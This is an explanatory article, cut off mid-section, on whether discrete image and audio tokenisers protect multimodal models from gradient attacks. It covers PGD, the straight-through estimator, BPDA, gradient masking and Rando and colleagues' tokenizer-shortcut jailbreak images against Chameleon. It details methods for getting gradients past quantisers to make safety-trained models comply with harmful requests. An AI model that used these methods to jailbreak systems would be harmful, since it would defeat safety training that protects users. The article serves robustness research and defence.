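# Does turning inputs into discrete tokens protect multimodal models from gradient-based attacks?

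## How images, sound and actions become tokens, and what a gradient attack needs

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on machine-learning systems and defences against them. Much of it concerns adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a neural network gives a wrong or harmful output. Attackers usually find them by following the network's gradient, the list of derivatives that show how much a chosen measure of the output would change if each input value increased slightly. Researchers have long used gradient attacks to make image classifiers mislabel pictures, and now also use them for jailbreaks, in which an altered image makes a safety-trained chatbot comply with a request it would normally refuse.

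Multimodal models, such as chatbots that accept pictures, handle text together with images, sound or robot movements. Some of them turn everything into tokens, which are items from a finite list. Text is easy to split into tokens. Images and sound need a component called a tokeniser, which usually works in two stages. An encoder network turns the raw input into vectors (lists of numbers), and a quantiser then replaces each vector with the nearest one from a fixed set. This replacement is discontinuous, so gradients do not pass through it. Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024) explain in *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models* that this hinders straightforward gradient attacks on such models.

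A gradient attack on a model that uses discrete tokens can fail because the attacker has no usable gradient, even though harmful inputs exist close to the original. It can also fail because no permitted change to the input is large enough to alter the tokens, so there is no harmful input within reach. The two failures look the same in an experiment, but only the second is lasting protection.

### The steps of a gradient attack

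The attacker first chooses a loss, a single number that measures how far the model's output is from the output the attacker wants. For a jailbreak, the loss is low when the model is likely to begin its reply by going along with the request. The attacker runs the model on the current image and computes the loss and its derivative with respect to every pixel value. Backpropagation, the procedure developers use in training to compute the derivative of a loss with respect to the weights, also gives the derivative with respect to the pixels when it is continued back to the input.

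Next comes the update. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, kept only the sign of each derivative and moved every pixel by the same amount ε in one step. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, studied the version with many small steps, projected gradient descent. For an attacker who wants to lower the loss, it reads:

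x_next = Π( x − α · sign(∂L/∂x) )

Here x is the current input, L the loss and α the step size. The symbol Π stands for projection: if a step has carried any value further than ε from the original input, the attacker pulls it back to the edge of the permitted range. The number ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change that the attacker may make to each input value. (An attacker who wants a classifier to be wrong in any way at all raises the loss on the correct label instead, and the minus sign becomes a plus.)

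Tiny changes to the inputs are enough for an attack because there are so many of them. Goodfellow and colleagues considered a single weighted sum inside a network, with n inputs and weights of average size m. Changing every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the sum by ε·m·n. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If the average weight size is 0.01, an illustrative figure, changing each value by 1/255 of the brightness range shifts the sum by about 5.9. Random noise of the same size would mostly cancel out.

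Mądry and colleagues tested how well projected gradient descent searches by restarting it from 100,000 random points within the budget around each of five test images. The runs ended at very similar loss values, and they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. This is decent evidence for ordinary image classifiers, whose gradients carry information, but it does not extend to a network with a quantiser in the path, where the derivative can be zero. The sign of zero is zero, so the attack then returns the image it started with, and its failure is very little evidence that the network is robust.

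### Continuous image features and image tokens

Many models that read images have no quantiser. In an adapter-based model, developers connect an existing image encoder to an existing language model by training an adapter, which maps the encoder's output into the space of vectors that the language model reads. LLaVA, an open model from 2023, uses a single linear layer as its adapter. Researchers sometimes call these vectors "soft tokens", but they can take any value rather than being drawn from a finite list. Every operation from pixel to output is differentiable.

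In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) ran projected gradient descent for up to 500 steps against LLaVA, two versions of MiniGPT-4, and LLaMA Adapter, and got the toxic output they were aiming for in 100% of cases. They did not tightly limit how much the images could change, but small changes were enough. LLaVA needed the least, with an average distortion of 0.86 (the square root of the summed squared changes), compared with 2.5 to 3.9 for the others, so design details affect how large a change the attack needs.

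The same researchers, Carlini and colleagues, had far less success with text, where an attacker must swap whole tokens and cannot make small adjustments. Against Vicuna, a safety-tuned chatbot, the better of two published text attacks succeeded at most 8% of the time when it could use 30 tokens. To test whether this meant that discrete inputs are safer, they ran the text attacks on puzzles built with the small model GPT-2, each with a solution already found by brute force. The stronger attack solved only 11.1% of them, and 30.6% when it could use ten times as many tokens, so it failed on most puzzles even though they were solvable. The researchers conjectured that a better search would break text-only models too. In the same year, Zou and colleagues published one, called GCG, which uses gradient information to help decide which text tokens to swap.

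Models that tokenise every input turn images into discrete tokens, as they do text. Rando and colleagues call them fusion models, because text and image tokens share one sequence from the start of training. Meta's Chameleon is an example. Developers choose this design mainly because it lets a model generate images as well as read them, rather than for security. The model predicts image tokens one at a time, and a decoder network turns them into pixels. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers* (Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues, 2026) lists Unified-IO, 4M and FuseLIP among the systems with such tokenisers, and describes the tokenisers as a popular alternative to the continuous encoders that adapter-based models use.

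### What a quantiser does

The most common design is vector quantisation. The encoder turns an image into a set of vectors, often one for each patch of the picture. The quantiser holds a codebook, a finite set of vectors e_1, e_2, … e_K that developers fit during training. For each encoder output h it computes

q = argmin over k of ‖h − e_k‖

which means: find the codebook vector at the smallest distance from h, and output its number. That number is the token. The next part of the model looks up a vector for it and never receives h itself. (It is convenient to write q for the chosen codebook vector as well as for its number.)

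Van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu (2017), in *Neural Discrete Representation Learning*, brought this design into modern neural networks under the name VQ-VAE. Their image tokeniser turned a picture of 128 by 128 pixels into a grid of 32 by 32 tokens, each from a codebook of 512, which took about 43 times fewer bits than the original. For speech, their encoder produced a sequence 64 times shorter than the waveform, again with 512 possible tokens. Speech rebuilt from these tokens kept the same words, but the waveform was quite different and the intonation had changed. Intuitively, tokenising should give some protection because it throws away most fine detail, and that is the kind of detail an attacker's faint pattern consists of.

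Finite scalar quantisation uses no learned codebook. In *Finite Scalar Quantization* (Mentzer, Minnen and colleagues, 2023), the encoder outputs only a few numbers per position, typically fewer than ten. The method squashes each number into a bounded range and rounds it to an integer. With three levels per number, the squashing function is tanh, which maps any value to between −1 and 1. Suppose the encoder outputs (0.2, 1.5, −0.9). Tanh turns this into roughly (0.20, 0.91, −0.72), which rounds to (0, 1, −1). Three numbers with three levels each give 3³ = 27 combinations, and each combination is one token. In general, d numbers with L levels each give L^d possible tokens.

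*Discrete Tokenization for Multimodal LLMs* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2025) sorts the many other variants into eight families. One that matters for audio, residual vector quantisation, works in stages. The first codebook supplies a rough match for h, the quantiser subtracts that match from h, a second codebook matches the remainder, and so on. The sum of the chosen vectors approximates h, and each position yields several tokens, from coarse to fine. Some robot models also choose their outputs from a finite list of action tokens, each standing for a range of movement or a compressed piece of a movement sequence.

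All of these designs divide the space of encoder outputs into cells. In vector quantisation, the cell of e_k contains every point closer to e_k than to any other codebook vector. In finite scalar quantisation, the cells are boxes on a fixed grid. The quantised output q is constant within a cell, so if an encoder output h is not on a boundary, a small enough change to h leaves q unchanged and the derivative is zero. At a boundary, q jumps and has no derivative. The boundaries take up no volume, so a typical h is not on one, and the derivative is zero "almost everywhere".

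For an attack this is decisive, because of the chain rule. The derivative of the loss with respect to the input is a product:

∂L/∂x = ∂L/∂q · ∂q/∂h · ∂h/∂x

The outer terms come from the language model and the encoder, and may be large. The middle term comes from the quantiser and is zero, so the product is zero.

### How developers train through the jump

Developers met this obstacle before attackers did. To train an encoder that sits in front of a quantiser, they need to know how a change in h would affect the loss, and the true derivative is no use for this. Their standard remedy is the straight-through estimator, which Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013) named in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*. The quantiser runs as normal in the forward pass, but in the backward pass the software replaces ∂q/∂h with 1 (or, for vectors, the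 identity matrix), which copies the gradient at q straight to h. Van den Oord and colleagues trained their tokeniser this way, Mentzer and colleagues did the same for finite scalar quantisation, and Bhagwatkar and colleagues describe it as the way encoder and codebook learn together.

Van den Oord and colleagues noted that the copied gradient can push an encoder output into a different cell on the next pass. In training, this lets the encoder find better tokens, but an attacker wants the same effect. The attacker computes the gradient the same way the developer does, but uses it to change the image instead of the encoder's weights. Anyone with a tokeniser's weights can therefore use this standard method to get a gradient past its quantiser.

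The copied gradient is a biased approximation, though *Variable-rate discrete representation learning* (2021) describes it as effective. The gradient can point the wrong way. Suppose the codebook is {0, 1} and the loss is (q − 0.4)². At q = 0, the loss is 0.16 and its derivative is −0.8, which suggests that raising h would lower the loss. But the only higher value q can take is 1, where the loss is 0.36. This happens because the estimator treats the loss as continuing smoothly between codebook vectors, while the model only uses the vectors themselves.

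The estimator also gives every point in a cell the same gradient, whether the point is near the boundary or in the middle. *Restructuring Vector Quantization with the Rotation Trick* (Fifty, Junkins and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this problem and proposed rotating and rescaling the gradient according to where h lies. The Gumbel-softmax instead replaces the hard choice with a weighted blend of codebook entries, which developers sharpen during training. An attacker can use any of these methods. But when van den Oord and colleagues tried to train from scratch with a similar soft substitute, their decoder learned to undo the blending and no real quantisation took place. A fair test of an attack runs the finished image through the real quantiser, because success with a soft substitute does not show that the image works against the real one.

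Copying the gradient across the quantiser also requires the vectors on both sides to have the same dimensions, as they do in a VQ-VAE. In a large multimodal model the dimensions may differ, because developers may train the tokeniser separately and give the language model its own vector for each token. An attacker then has to build a mapping between the two vector spaces, which takes work but requires access to nothing beyond the weights.

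### A worked example

A model with one input and two tokens is enough to show the difference between a missing gradient and a real barrier. The encoder is h = 2x, the codebook is {0, 1}, and q is the codebook entry nearer to h. The attacker wants token 1 and therefore uses the loss (q − 1)². The input starts at x = 0.20.

At the start h = 0.40, which is nearer to 0 than to 1, so q = 0 and the loss is 1. The true derivative is 0, because q stays at 0 for every x below 0.25. An attacker who relies on it makes no progress. The straight-through estimator gives a different number. The derivative of the loss with respect to q is 2(q − 1) = −2, the quantiser counts as 1, the encoder contributes 2, and the product is −4. A negative derivative means that raising x should lower the loss. The attacker takes signed steps of 0.03:

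| | x | h = 2x | q | Loss | True derivative | Straight-through derivative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −4 |
| After one step | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −4 |
| After two steps | 0.26 | 0.52 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After one step the loss is still 1, and an attacker watching only the loss might give up. The second step moves h past 0.5, which flips the token and lowers the loss to 0. The harmful input was 0.06 away from the starting point, and the attacker had lacked only the direction to move in.

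If the attacker has a budget of 0.04, the input must stay between 0.16 and 0.24. Then h can reach 0.48 at most, so the token is always 0. The straight-through derivative is still −4 and still has the right sign, but neither following it nor trying every permitted input can change the token.

Gradient masking occurs when a model looks robust because the attacker's gradient is useless, although harmful inputs still exist nearby. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) uses the narrower term "shattered gradients" for cases where a defence makes the gradient nonexistent or incorrect, for instance through a non-differentiable step. The general method for attacking through such a step is BPDA (backward pass differentiable approximation), which replaces the step's gradient with that of a smooth approximation. The straight-through estimator is the simplest form of BPDA.

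The barrier that holds at a budget of 0.04 is a margin. The margin of an encoded input is the distance it must move before the quantiser assigns a different token. For vector quantisation it has an exact formula. If e_a is the nearest codebook vector and e_b is another, the boundary between their cells lies halfway between them, and the distance from h to that boundary is

( ‖h − e_b‖² − ‖h − e_a‖² ) / ( 2 ‖e_a − e_b‖ )

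The margin is the smallest such distance over all e_b. In the example it is (0.36 − 0.16) / 2 = 0.10.

But the attacker changes x, not h. Since the encoder doubles every change, a margin of 0.10 in h is only 0.05 in x. If the encoder were h = 20x and the input started at x = 0.02, h would still be 0.40, but with the same quantiser a change of just over 0.005 in x would flip the token. So the protection depends at least as much on how strongly the encoder amplifies changes as on the codebook. Real encoders have many thousands of inputs, and the arithmetic of Goodfellow and colleagues applies to them. With weights averaging 0.01, as before, an attacker can shift a weighted sum by 0.10 by changing about 2,550 of 150,528 colour values by one brightness level each.

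The training loss of van den Oord and colleagues includes a "commitment" term that pulls each encoder output towards its codebook vector, which tends to keep normal images away from cell boundaries. But the term does not limit the most important factor, which is how far the encoder output moves when someone deliberately alters the image. Bhagwatkar and colleagues explain that encoder outputs that stay close enough keep the same token, while small shifts near a boundary can change it.

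Flipping one token may also achieve nothing, because a 32 by 32 grid leaves the language model with 1,023 others and a jailbreak needs a combination that changes the reply. If no token can flip within the budget, the attack must fail, because the model receives exactly the same sequence as before. But the margin doesn't show whether an attack will succeed when some tokens can flip, since that depends on the rest of the model.

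A margin protects only against an attacker who must limit how much the input changes. Carlini and colleagues distinguish a malicious user, who sends an image of their own making, from a malicious third party, who plants something in data that an honest user passes to the model. The third party may have to keep the alteration unnoticeable, but the malicious user does not, so Rando and colleagues let their images drift arbitrarily far from the starting picture. An ordinary margin does not stop such a user, who can keep altering the image until the tokens change.

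### Where in the model the quantiser sits

Models discretise at several points, and a quantiser can hinder a gradient attack only if it lies between the attacker's input and the loss.

Values first become discrete in the input itself. An ordinary image file stores each colour value as one of 256 levels, so it discards anything finer than 1/255 of the range. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a classifier should ignore changes too small for the file to record. They then changed the answer of GoogLeNet, a leading classifier of the time, with an ε of 0.007, which corresponded to the smallest step an 8-bit image can represent. Rounding at the input offers some protection in principle, but 256 levels are so fine that it gave almost none here. The attacker can also still use the gradient, by treating pixel values as continuous during the search and rounding them at the end.

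The quantiser in an image or audio tokeniser sits deeper, after the encoder network. It is also between the input and the loss, so the true gradient can vanish, and each encoded vector may have to move some distance before its token changes.

Output tokens differ from input tokens because a gradient attack doesn't have to pass through the step that picks them. A language model computes a probability for every token it might write next, then picks one. The attacker's loss uses the probabilities, so it is measured before the pick. Carlini and colleagues therefore built a differentiable path only from the pixels to the output scores. In a longer reply, each token the model writes becomes part of its input for the next one. They handled this by computing the loss as if the model had already written the earlier tokens of the target reply, which removes the picking step from the calculation. Image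 classifiers also end by choosing one label from a finite list, and that choice has never shielded them from gradient attacks. Action tokens therefore don't block gradient attacks on a robot model that takes in continuous camera features.

### What the attacker can see

The discussion so far assumes white-box access, meaning that the attacker has the model's weights and can use them to compute derivatives. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), defines white-box attacks more broadly, as attacks with full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. It includes adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence they face. In the worked example, the straight-through attack is adaptive and the attack with the true gradient is not. With black-box access, an attacker can only send inputs and see outputs. NIST calls black-box attacks the most practical because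 they need only the interface any user has. It also describes a range of gray-box cases in between, such as knowing a model's architecture but not its weights.

An attacker who cannot see a model's weights cannot compute its gradients, whether or not the model uses tokens. So if an attack on a commercial product fails, the tokeniser may not be the reason.

Attackers who don't have a model's weights can still use gradients from another model. An attack transfers if an input optimised on one model also works on a different one. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) sent inputs to an image classifier hosted by the company MetaMind, recorded the labels it returned, and trained a substitute network to imitate them. They then ran a gradient attack on the substitute, and MetaMind's classifier mislabelled 84.24% of the resulting images. With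 simpler substitutes, the rates were 96.19% for a model hosted by Amazon and 88.94% for one hosted by Google. These were small classifiers, which are much easier to fool than it is to steer the reply of a large multimodal model, so the rates are weak evidence about jailbreaks.

Papernot and colleagues found that the substitute-model attack also got past defences that had made adversarial examples harder to compute, because a defence on the target doesn't change the substitute's gradients. The same attack can get past a quantiser that only hides the gradient. It fails against the toy model with a budget of 0.04 because no permitted input produces a different token, whichever model the attacker uses to search for one.

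## Quantised image classifiers and the attacks that got round them

In 2018, researchers ran the first thorough test of whether discrete inputs could stop gradient attacks, using image classifiers. In *Thermometer Encoding*, Buckman, Roy and colleagues (2018) replaced every colour value in an image with a short string of zeros and ones before passing it to the network, and reported a large gain in robustness. The same year, three other researchers showed that almost all of this gain appeared only because the attack used to measure it was weak.

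### Thermometer encoding

A thermometer code with l levels has l digits. Digit k is 1 if the colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1, is above k/l, and 0 otherwise. With ten levels, a value of 0.66 becomes 1111110000, because it is above 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.6, but not above 0.7. A value of 0.69 has the same code, and 0.71 becomes 1111111000.

The reason to expect protection was Goodfellow and colleagues' argument that networks behave in a largely linear way, so that thousands of tiny changes add up. An ordinary first layer multiplies each colour value by a weight, so its response to that value is a straight line. With a thermometer code, the layer has a separate weight for each digit, so its response can step up or down by any amount at each threshold. Buckman and colleagues wanted to break the linearity this way, and they presented evidence that their networks found more non-linear boundaries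 between classes.

The code also gives each value a small margin before a digit flips. The main tests let an attacker change each value by up to 0.031, about eight of the 256 brightness levels. If values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, about 56% of them would lie within 0.031 of one of the nine thresholds in a ten-level code. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, has 3,072 colour values, so an attacker could flip a digit in about 1,700 of them. *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) describes thermometer encoding as essentially rounding to fewer colours, with a more elaborate code meant to break gradient descent. It argues, from theory and from experiments on CIFAR-10, that rounding pixels is unlikely to protect such images. Coarser rounding widens the margins, but it can also merge images from different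 classes, which reduces accuracy.

Ordinary gradient descent does not work on the discrete codes, so Buckman and colleagues built an attack that searches over them, called LS-PGA (logit-space projected gradient ascent). They used it to measure robustness and for adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked inputs so that it learns to resist them. They reported raising the best accuracy achieved under the strongest known white-box attack from 50.00% to 79.16% on CIFAR-10, and from 93.20% to 94.30% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The CIFAR-10 record came from combining the encoding with adversarial training.

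### How BPDA gets through a discrete step

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences accepted at the same conference as thermometer encoding. All nine were supposed to withstand white-box attacks, but none had a proof. Seven relied on the attacker having no useful gradient. The researchers got round six of these completely and one partially.

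Thermometer encoding was a case of shattered gradients. Their method for such cases, BPDA, goes as follows:

1. Find the step that has no useful derivative, and choose a smooth function whose output is roughly the same.
2. Run the current image through the real network, including the real discrete step, and compute the loss.
3. Backpropagate from the loss to the pixels, using the smooth function's derivative in place of the discrete step's.
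4. Update the image as in any gradient attack, and return to step 2.

When a defence merely rounds colours, the smooth function can be the identity, as in the straight-through estimator. A thermometer code turns one number into ten, so Athalye and colleagues needed a different substitute. For digit k they used

g_k(x) = min( max( x − k/l, 0 ), 1 )

For x = 0.66 and ten levels, this gives 0.56, 0.46, 0.36, 0.26, 0.16, 0.06 and four zeros. Rounding each number up produces the thermometer code. (The paper specifies rounding down, which would produce only zeros.) The first six numbers rise one for one with the colour value, so the attack adds up the loss derivatives for those six digits and treats the sum as the derivative for the pixel. This is crude because it ignores, for example, the seventh digit, which would flip next if the pixel became brighter. But the direction only has to be roughly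 right on average over many steps, and Athalye and colleagues found that BPDA often just needs more steps than an ordinary attack.

The attack has to keep the real discrete step in the forward pass and use the smooth substitute only in the backward pass. With the substitute in both passes, the attack was many times less effective against thermometer encoding and did not work at all against another defence.

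The results on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.031 were:

| Network | Accuracy under LS-PGA | Accuracy under the stronger attack |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding alone | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| Adversarial training alone | not applicable | 47% |

The stronger attack is BPDA in the first two rows and ordinary projected gradient descent in the third, where the network has no discrete step. The encoding by itself gave no measurable protection, and accuracy fell to 1% even with half the budget. The combined network's robustness came from adversarial training, but its accuracy under attack was 17 points lower than adversarial training achieved without the encoding. Athalye and colleagues attribute this gap to the training examples, which came from LS-PGA, a weak attack. A network trained only against weak attacks cannot resist a strong one.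 The table therefore doesn't show that the encoding itself does harm, since a thermometer network trained on BPDA examples might have done better than 30%.

Simple rounding did no better. Another of the nine defences was a group of image transformations that included JPEG compression and rounding brightness to fewer levels. BPDA with the identity function defeated both. The strongest transformation in the group was random as well as non-differentiable, so the researchers combined BPDA with averaging over the randomness, and every time they made the classifier give the wrong label they had chosen.

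### Warning signs of gradient masking

Athalye and colleagues listed five results that point to a bad attack and not to a strong defence:

- A one-step attack does better than one with many steps. Many small steps allow corrections along the way, so they should find at least as much. If they find less, the search is probably stuck.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box attack. Someone with the weights can do everything that someone without them can, so the extra information should never hurt. If it does, the gradient is misleading.
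- An attack with no limit on the change falls short of 100% success. With unlimited changes, an attacker could simply turn the image into a picture of something else. Harmful inputs therefore certainly exist, and the attack has missed them.
- Random sampling finds harmful inputs where the gradient attack finds none. Trying 100,000 or more random points within the budget is a very inefficient search, and it should not beat a working gradient.
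- A larger budget does not bring more success. Every input allowed under a small budget is also allowed under a larger one, so success should rise with the budget.

In the toy model with one input and two tokens, the attack that uses the true gradient fails at every budget, so it shows the third and fifth signs. The straight-through attack shows neither, because it succeeds once the budget exceeds the margin.

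Thermometer encoding showed the second sign of masking from the start. In tests by Buckman and colleagues, adversarial images made on an ordinary adversarially trained network and then transferred to theirs cut its accuracy to 67%, while their white-box attack cut it only to 80%. A defence that shows none of the signs is not necessarily robust. Athalye and colleagues cautioned that their list may not cover every case of masking, and they pointed out that a defender has to show that no attack works, because an attacker needs only one that does.

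### Randomised discretisation

*Defending against Whitebox Adversarial Attacks via Randomized Discretization* (Zhang and Liang, 2019) describes a discrete defence that was designed with these attacks in mind and does not depend on hiding the gradient. The defence picks a few colours from the image itself (two for MNIST, five for larger photographs), adds random noise to every pixel, and replaces each noisy pixel with the nearest of the chosen colours. The resulting image goes to an existing classifier, which needs no retraining.

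A pixel close to one of the chosen colours will almost always be assigned that colour, whatever the attacker does within the perturbation limit. A pixel halfway between two colours would be the easiest target in a plain quantiser, because a tiny change could switch its colour. Here the noise already makes that pixel's colour nearly random, so a small change only slightly shifts the odds.

Zhang and Liang turned this into a guarantee. Because of the noise, an image corresponds to a probability distribution over processed images, and so does the attacked version. Let D be an upper bound on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. Define the classifier's lead as the probability that it gives the correct label minus the probability of the likeliest wrong one. Then

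lead on the attacked image ≥ lead on the original − √(2D)

So if D is less than half the square of the original lead, the correct label remains the most likely one. This holds for every attack within the budget, including attacks nobody has invented yet. The defender classifies the image many times with fresh noise and takes the most common answer, and the chance of error shrinks exponentially with the number of repetitions. (The formal statement in the paper has the inequality between D and the lead the wrong way round, but the derivation makes the intended direction clear.)

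The guarantee assumes that no colour value changes by more than ε and that the attacker cannot predict the noise. The defender also has to estimate the lead, and usually D, by sampling. The most serious limitation is that D adds up contributions from all the pixels. With noise alone it is nε²/(2σ²), where n is the number of colour values and σ the strength of the noise. For a photograph of 299 by 299 pixels and the paper's σ of 32, on a brightness scale of 0 to 255, a change of one level gives D ≈ 131. Even a classifier that is always right on the original needs D below 0.5. Discretising merges many values into a few colours, which discards part of the difference between the two images and cut the bound to about a third, or roughly 44. Getting below 0.5 would still require an ε of about a tenth of one brightness level. Zhang and Liang found similar limits in practice. On photographs from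 ImageNet, a large standard collection, they could certify images only for ε below 0.1, which is finer than an image file can record.

The guarantee was more useful on MNIST, where the images are small and nearly black and white. A version of the defence that first shrank the image certified a larger share of images than the undefended network classified correctly under attack, at every attack budget tested.

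The measured results went well beyond what they could prove. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with budgets in brightness levels, accuracy under attack was:

| Defence | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0% | 6.0% | 2.3% |
| Rounding each colour to four levels | 20.4% | 8.7% | 3.4% |
| Noise alone | 57.3% | 29.9% | 11.4% |
| Noise and discretisation | 56.0% | 46.0% | 29.4% |

Adding discretisation to noise did not improve accuracy at the smallest attack budget, but raised it by 18 points at the largest. When Zhang and Liang switched the noise off, accuracy fell to very low levels, so discretisation seemed to help only when combined with randomness. The defence also lowered accuracy on unaltered images. A variant with less noise scored 88.6% on these, against 97.1% for the undefended classifier.

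The measured figures may be best treated as upper limits. Zhang and Liang generated their attack images on a smooth version of the classifier, which blends the chosen colours, and then tested them on the discrete version. This two-way substitution had worked poorly against thermometer encoding, but it is less of a worry here because the smooth version, whose gradients are genuine, held up about equally well. However, they ran only 10 steps per image (each using the average of 100 noisy gradients), whereas Athalye and colleagues had used between 100 and 10,000 steps.

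Later tests were mixed. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019) included the smooth version among 16 models that they attacked in many ways. It classified only 52.4% of unaltered ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 78.0% for an undefended network. Under white-box attack, an adversarially trained network did better than every other ImageNet model in the comparison, including this one. The smooth version did do well against black-box attacks that estimate a direction from repeated queries. Dong and colleagues thought this was because random answers make such estimates unreliable. That would make harmful inputs harder to find, but it doesn't show that they are rare. They used a common set of attacks, averaging over the noise, and designed none specifically for randomised discretisation.

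*On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018) tests a related defence that randomises the image before reducing its colours. The results suggest a small benefit. BPDA combined with averaging over the randomness defeated the defence, but it needed a distortion above 0.025, while less than 0.02 was enough against defences without randomness.

Randomness also makes evaluation harder. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends first testing an attack with the noise fixed to a single draw. If the attack still fails, the noise is not the reason, and the attack is probably broken. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) converted several randomised defences into deterministic ones. None became less robust, so the protection in those defences had come from something other than randomness.

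### A higher standard for adaptive attacks

Hardly any paper proposing a defence in 2017 tested it with an adaptive attack, but by 2020 nearly all did. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) took thirteen defences from leading conferences, most of which had come with adaptive tests. Using no new techniques, they substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. The original evaluators had often reused an attack, such as BPDA, that had beaten an earlier defence, without working out what the new defence required.

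One of the thirteen defences, k-winners-take-all, resembled a quantiser. Each layer of the network keeps only its largest outputs and sets the rest to zero. Its designers chose this discontinuity to disrupt the gradient, much as *Q-MLLM* (2025) later did with a vector quantiser in a multimodal model. The designers of k-winners-take-all reported 13.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, and 50.0% with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues plotted the loss around ordinary images and saw plateaus separated by jumps, some of them reached by changing the image by less than 0.1%. A gradient computed on one plateau doesn't predict the loss on the next, so they averaged the gradient over 20,000 random perturbations of the image at each step, which smooths out the jumps and leaves the overall slope. Accuracy fell to 0%, and to 0.16% with adversarial training. As with thermometer encoding,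 adding the discontinuity made adversarial training less effective.

A thought experiment from the same work shows that a network can lack usable gradients without being robust. If an undefended network's final scores are rounded extremely finely, its answers barely change, but a naive gradient attack fails. The attacker can get round this by changing the input slightly and seeing how the scores move, or by deleting the rounding. One of the thirteen defences had done something similar by accident. Its last operation was log(exp(y)), which mathematically returns y unchanged but makes the computed gradients unstable, and removing it broke the defence. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) describes the same false security in networks whose internal numbers are heavily rounded. Attackers can search for an attack on a full-precision version and transfer it to the rounded one.

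Testing a randomised defence takes more than averaging over its noise. One of the thirteen defences detected attacks by adding noise to the image and checking how much the classifier's scores moved. Its designers tested it with projected gradient descent averaged over the noise and reported a detection rate of 71.4%. Tramèr and colleagues kept the averaging but cut detection to zero by changing the loss, so that the attacked image's scores would match those of a normal picture from another class. Zhang and Liang had also relied on averaging with standard losses, so a better attack might do more damage than they measured, though their certificates don't depend on any attack. Another randomised defence misclassified untouched images 5 to 10% of the time because of its own noise, and an attacker could beat it by submitting the same image until it made a mistake.

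Tramèr and colleagues concluded that no fixed recipe can serve as an adaptive test. The attacker should include the whole defence where possible, find the part that matters most, and choose a loss that improves as the attack gets closer to success. It is also worth trying gradient-free methods and running them until they stop improving. Tramèr and colleagues said a claim of robustness needs this kind of test, but they did not call the thirteen ideas worthless.

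They also doubted that transfer attacks could substitute for direct ones. Two networks with the same architecture can differ a lot internally if their training started from different random weights, and even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time. If a defended model is supposed to keep 40% accuracy under attack, its accuracy will usually stay above that under a transfer attack, even if the model has no real robustness.

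## Chameleon: attacking a model that reads images as tokens

Chameleon has its quantiser between a deep encoder network and a language model, whereas the discrete classifiers of 2018 quantised single colour values at the input. An attacker also wants to steer Chameleon's whole written reply instead of changing one label. In October 2024, Rando and colleagues published the first end-to-end gradient attacks that used images against such a model. With a smooth network in place of the quantiser, their images made Chameleon comply with about 70% of harmful requests. With the real quantiser restored, the better of their two methods succeeded on 47.5% of the requests and the other on none.

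### How Chameleon reads an image

Chameleon's encoder turns a 512-by-512-pixel image into 1,024 vectors, and the quantiser replaces each one with the nearest entry in a codebook of 8,192. *MoMa* (Lin, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024), a later Meta paper that builds on the same design, reports that text and image tokens share one vocabulary of 65,536 entries, including the 8,192 image tokens. According to *Analyzing The Language of Visual Tokens* (2024), each codebook vector has 256 numbers, and Meta trained the tokeniser from scratch on licensed images.

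Choosing one of 8,192 entries takes 13 bits, so the whole image becomes 13,312 bits, about 470 times fewer than the raw pixels. The early tokeniser of van den Oord and colleagues compressed images by a factor of 43. If discarding detail protects a model, it should protect Chameleon more than most models.

But 13,312 bits still leave an attacker a lot of room. Rando and colleagues compared their images with GCG, the gradient-guided text attack. Their images took up about 50 times as many tokens as the attack text, so the text was roughly 20 tokens long. Even if each text token could be any of the 57,344 non-image entries in the vocabulary, the attacker would have only about 316 bits to choose.

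Chameleon's language model has its own vector for each token, separate from the codebook's. The straight-through estimator therefore can't copy a gradient directly from the language model to the encoder, and an attacker needs another way to pass gradients between them.

### The tokenizer shortcut

Rando and colleagues trained a small network, which they call a tokenizer shortcut. It maps the encoder's output directly to input the language model can read, skipping the conversion to discrete tokens. Every step from pixel to reply is then differentiable, so the attacker can run ordinary gradient descent on the image.

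Let h be one of the 1,024 encoder outputs, k(h) the token that the real quantiser assigns to it, and v_k the language model's vector for token k. The unmodified model feeds v_k(h) to its language model, so this is the vector the network has to approximate. The researchers tried two ways of doing this.

The embedding shortcut outputs a vector directly in the language model's space. Rando and colleagues trained it to match v_k(h), using cosine similarity to measure agreement. (They describe the training as minimising the similarity, which would push the two vectors apart, so they must mean cosine distance.) Cosine similarity compares only directions, so a vector with the right direction and three times the right length counts as a perfect match.

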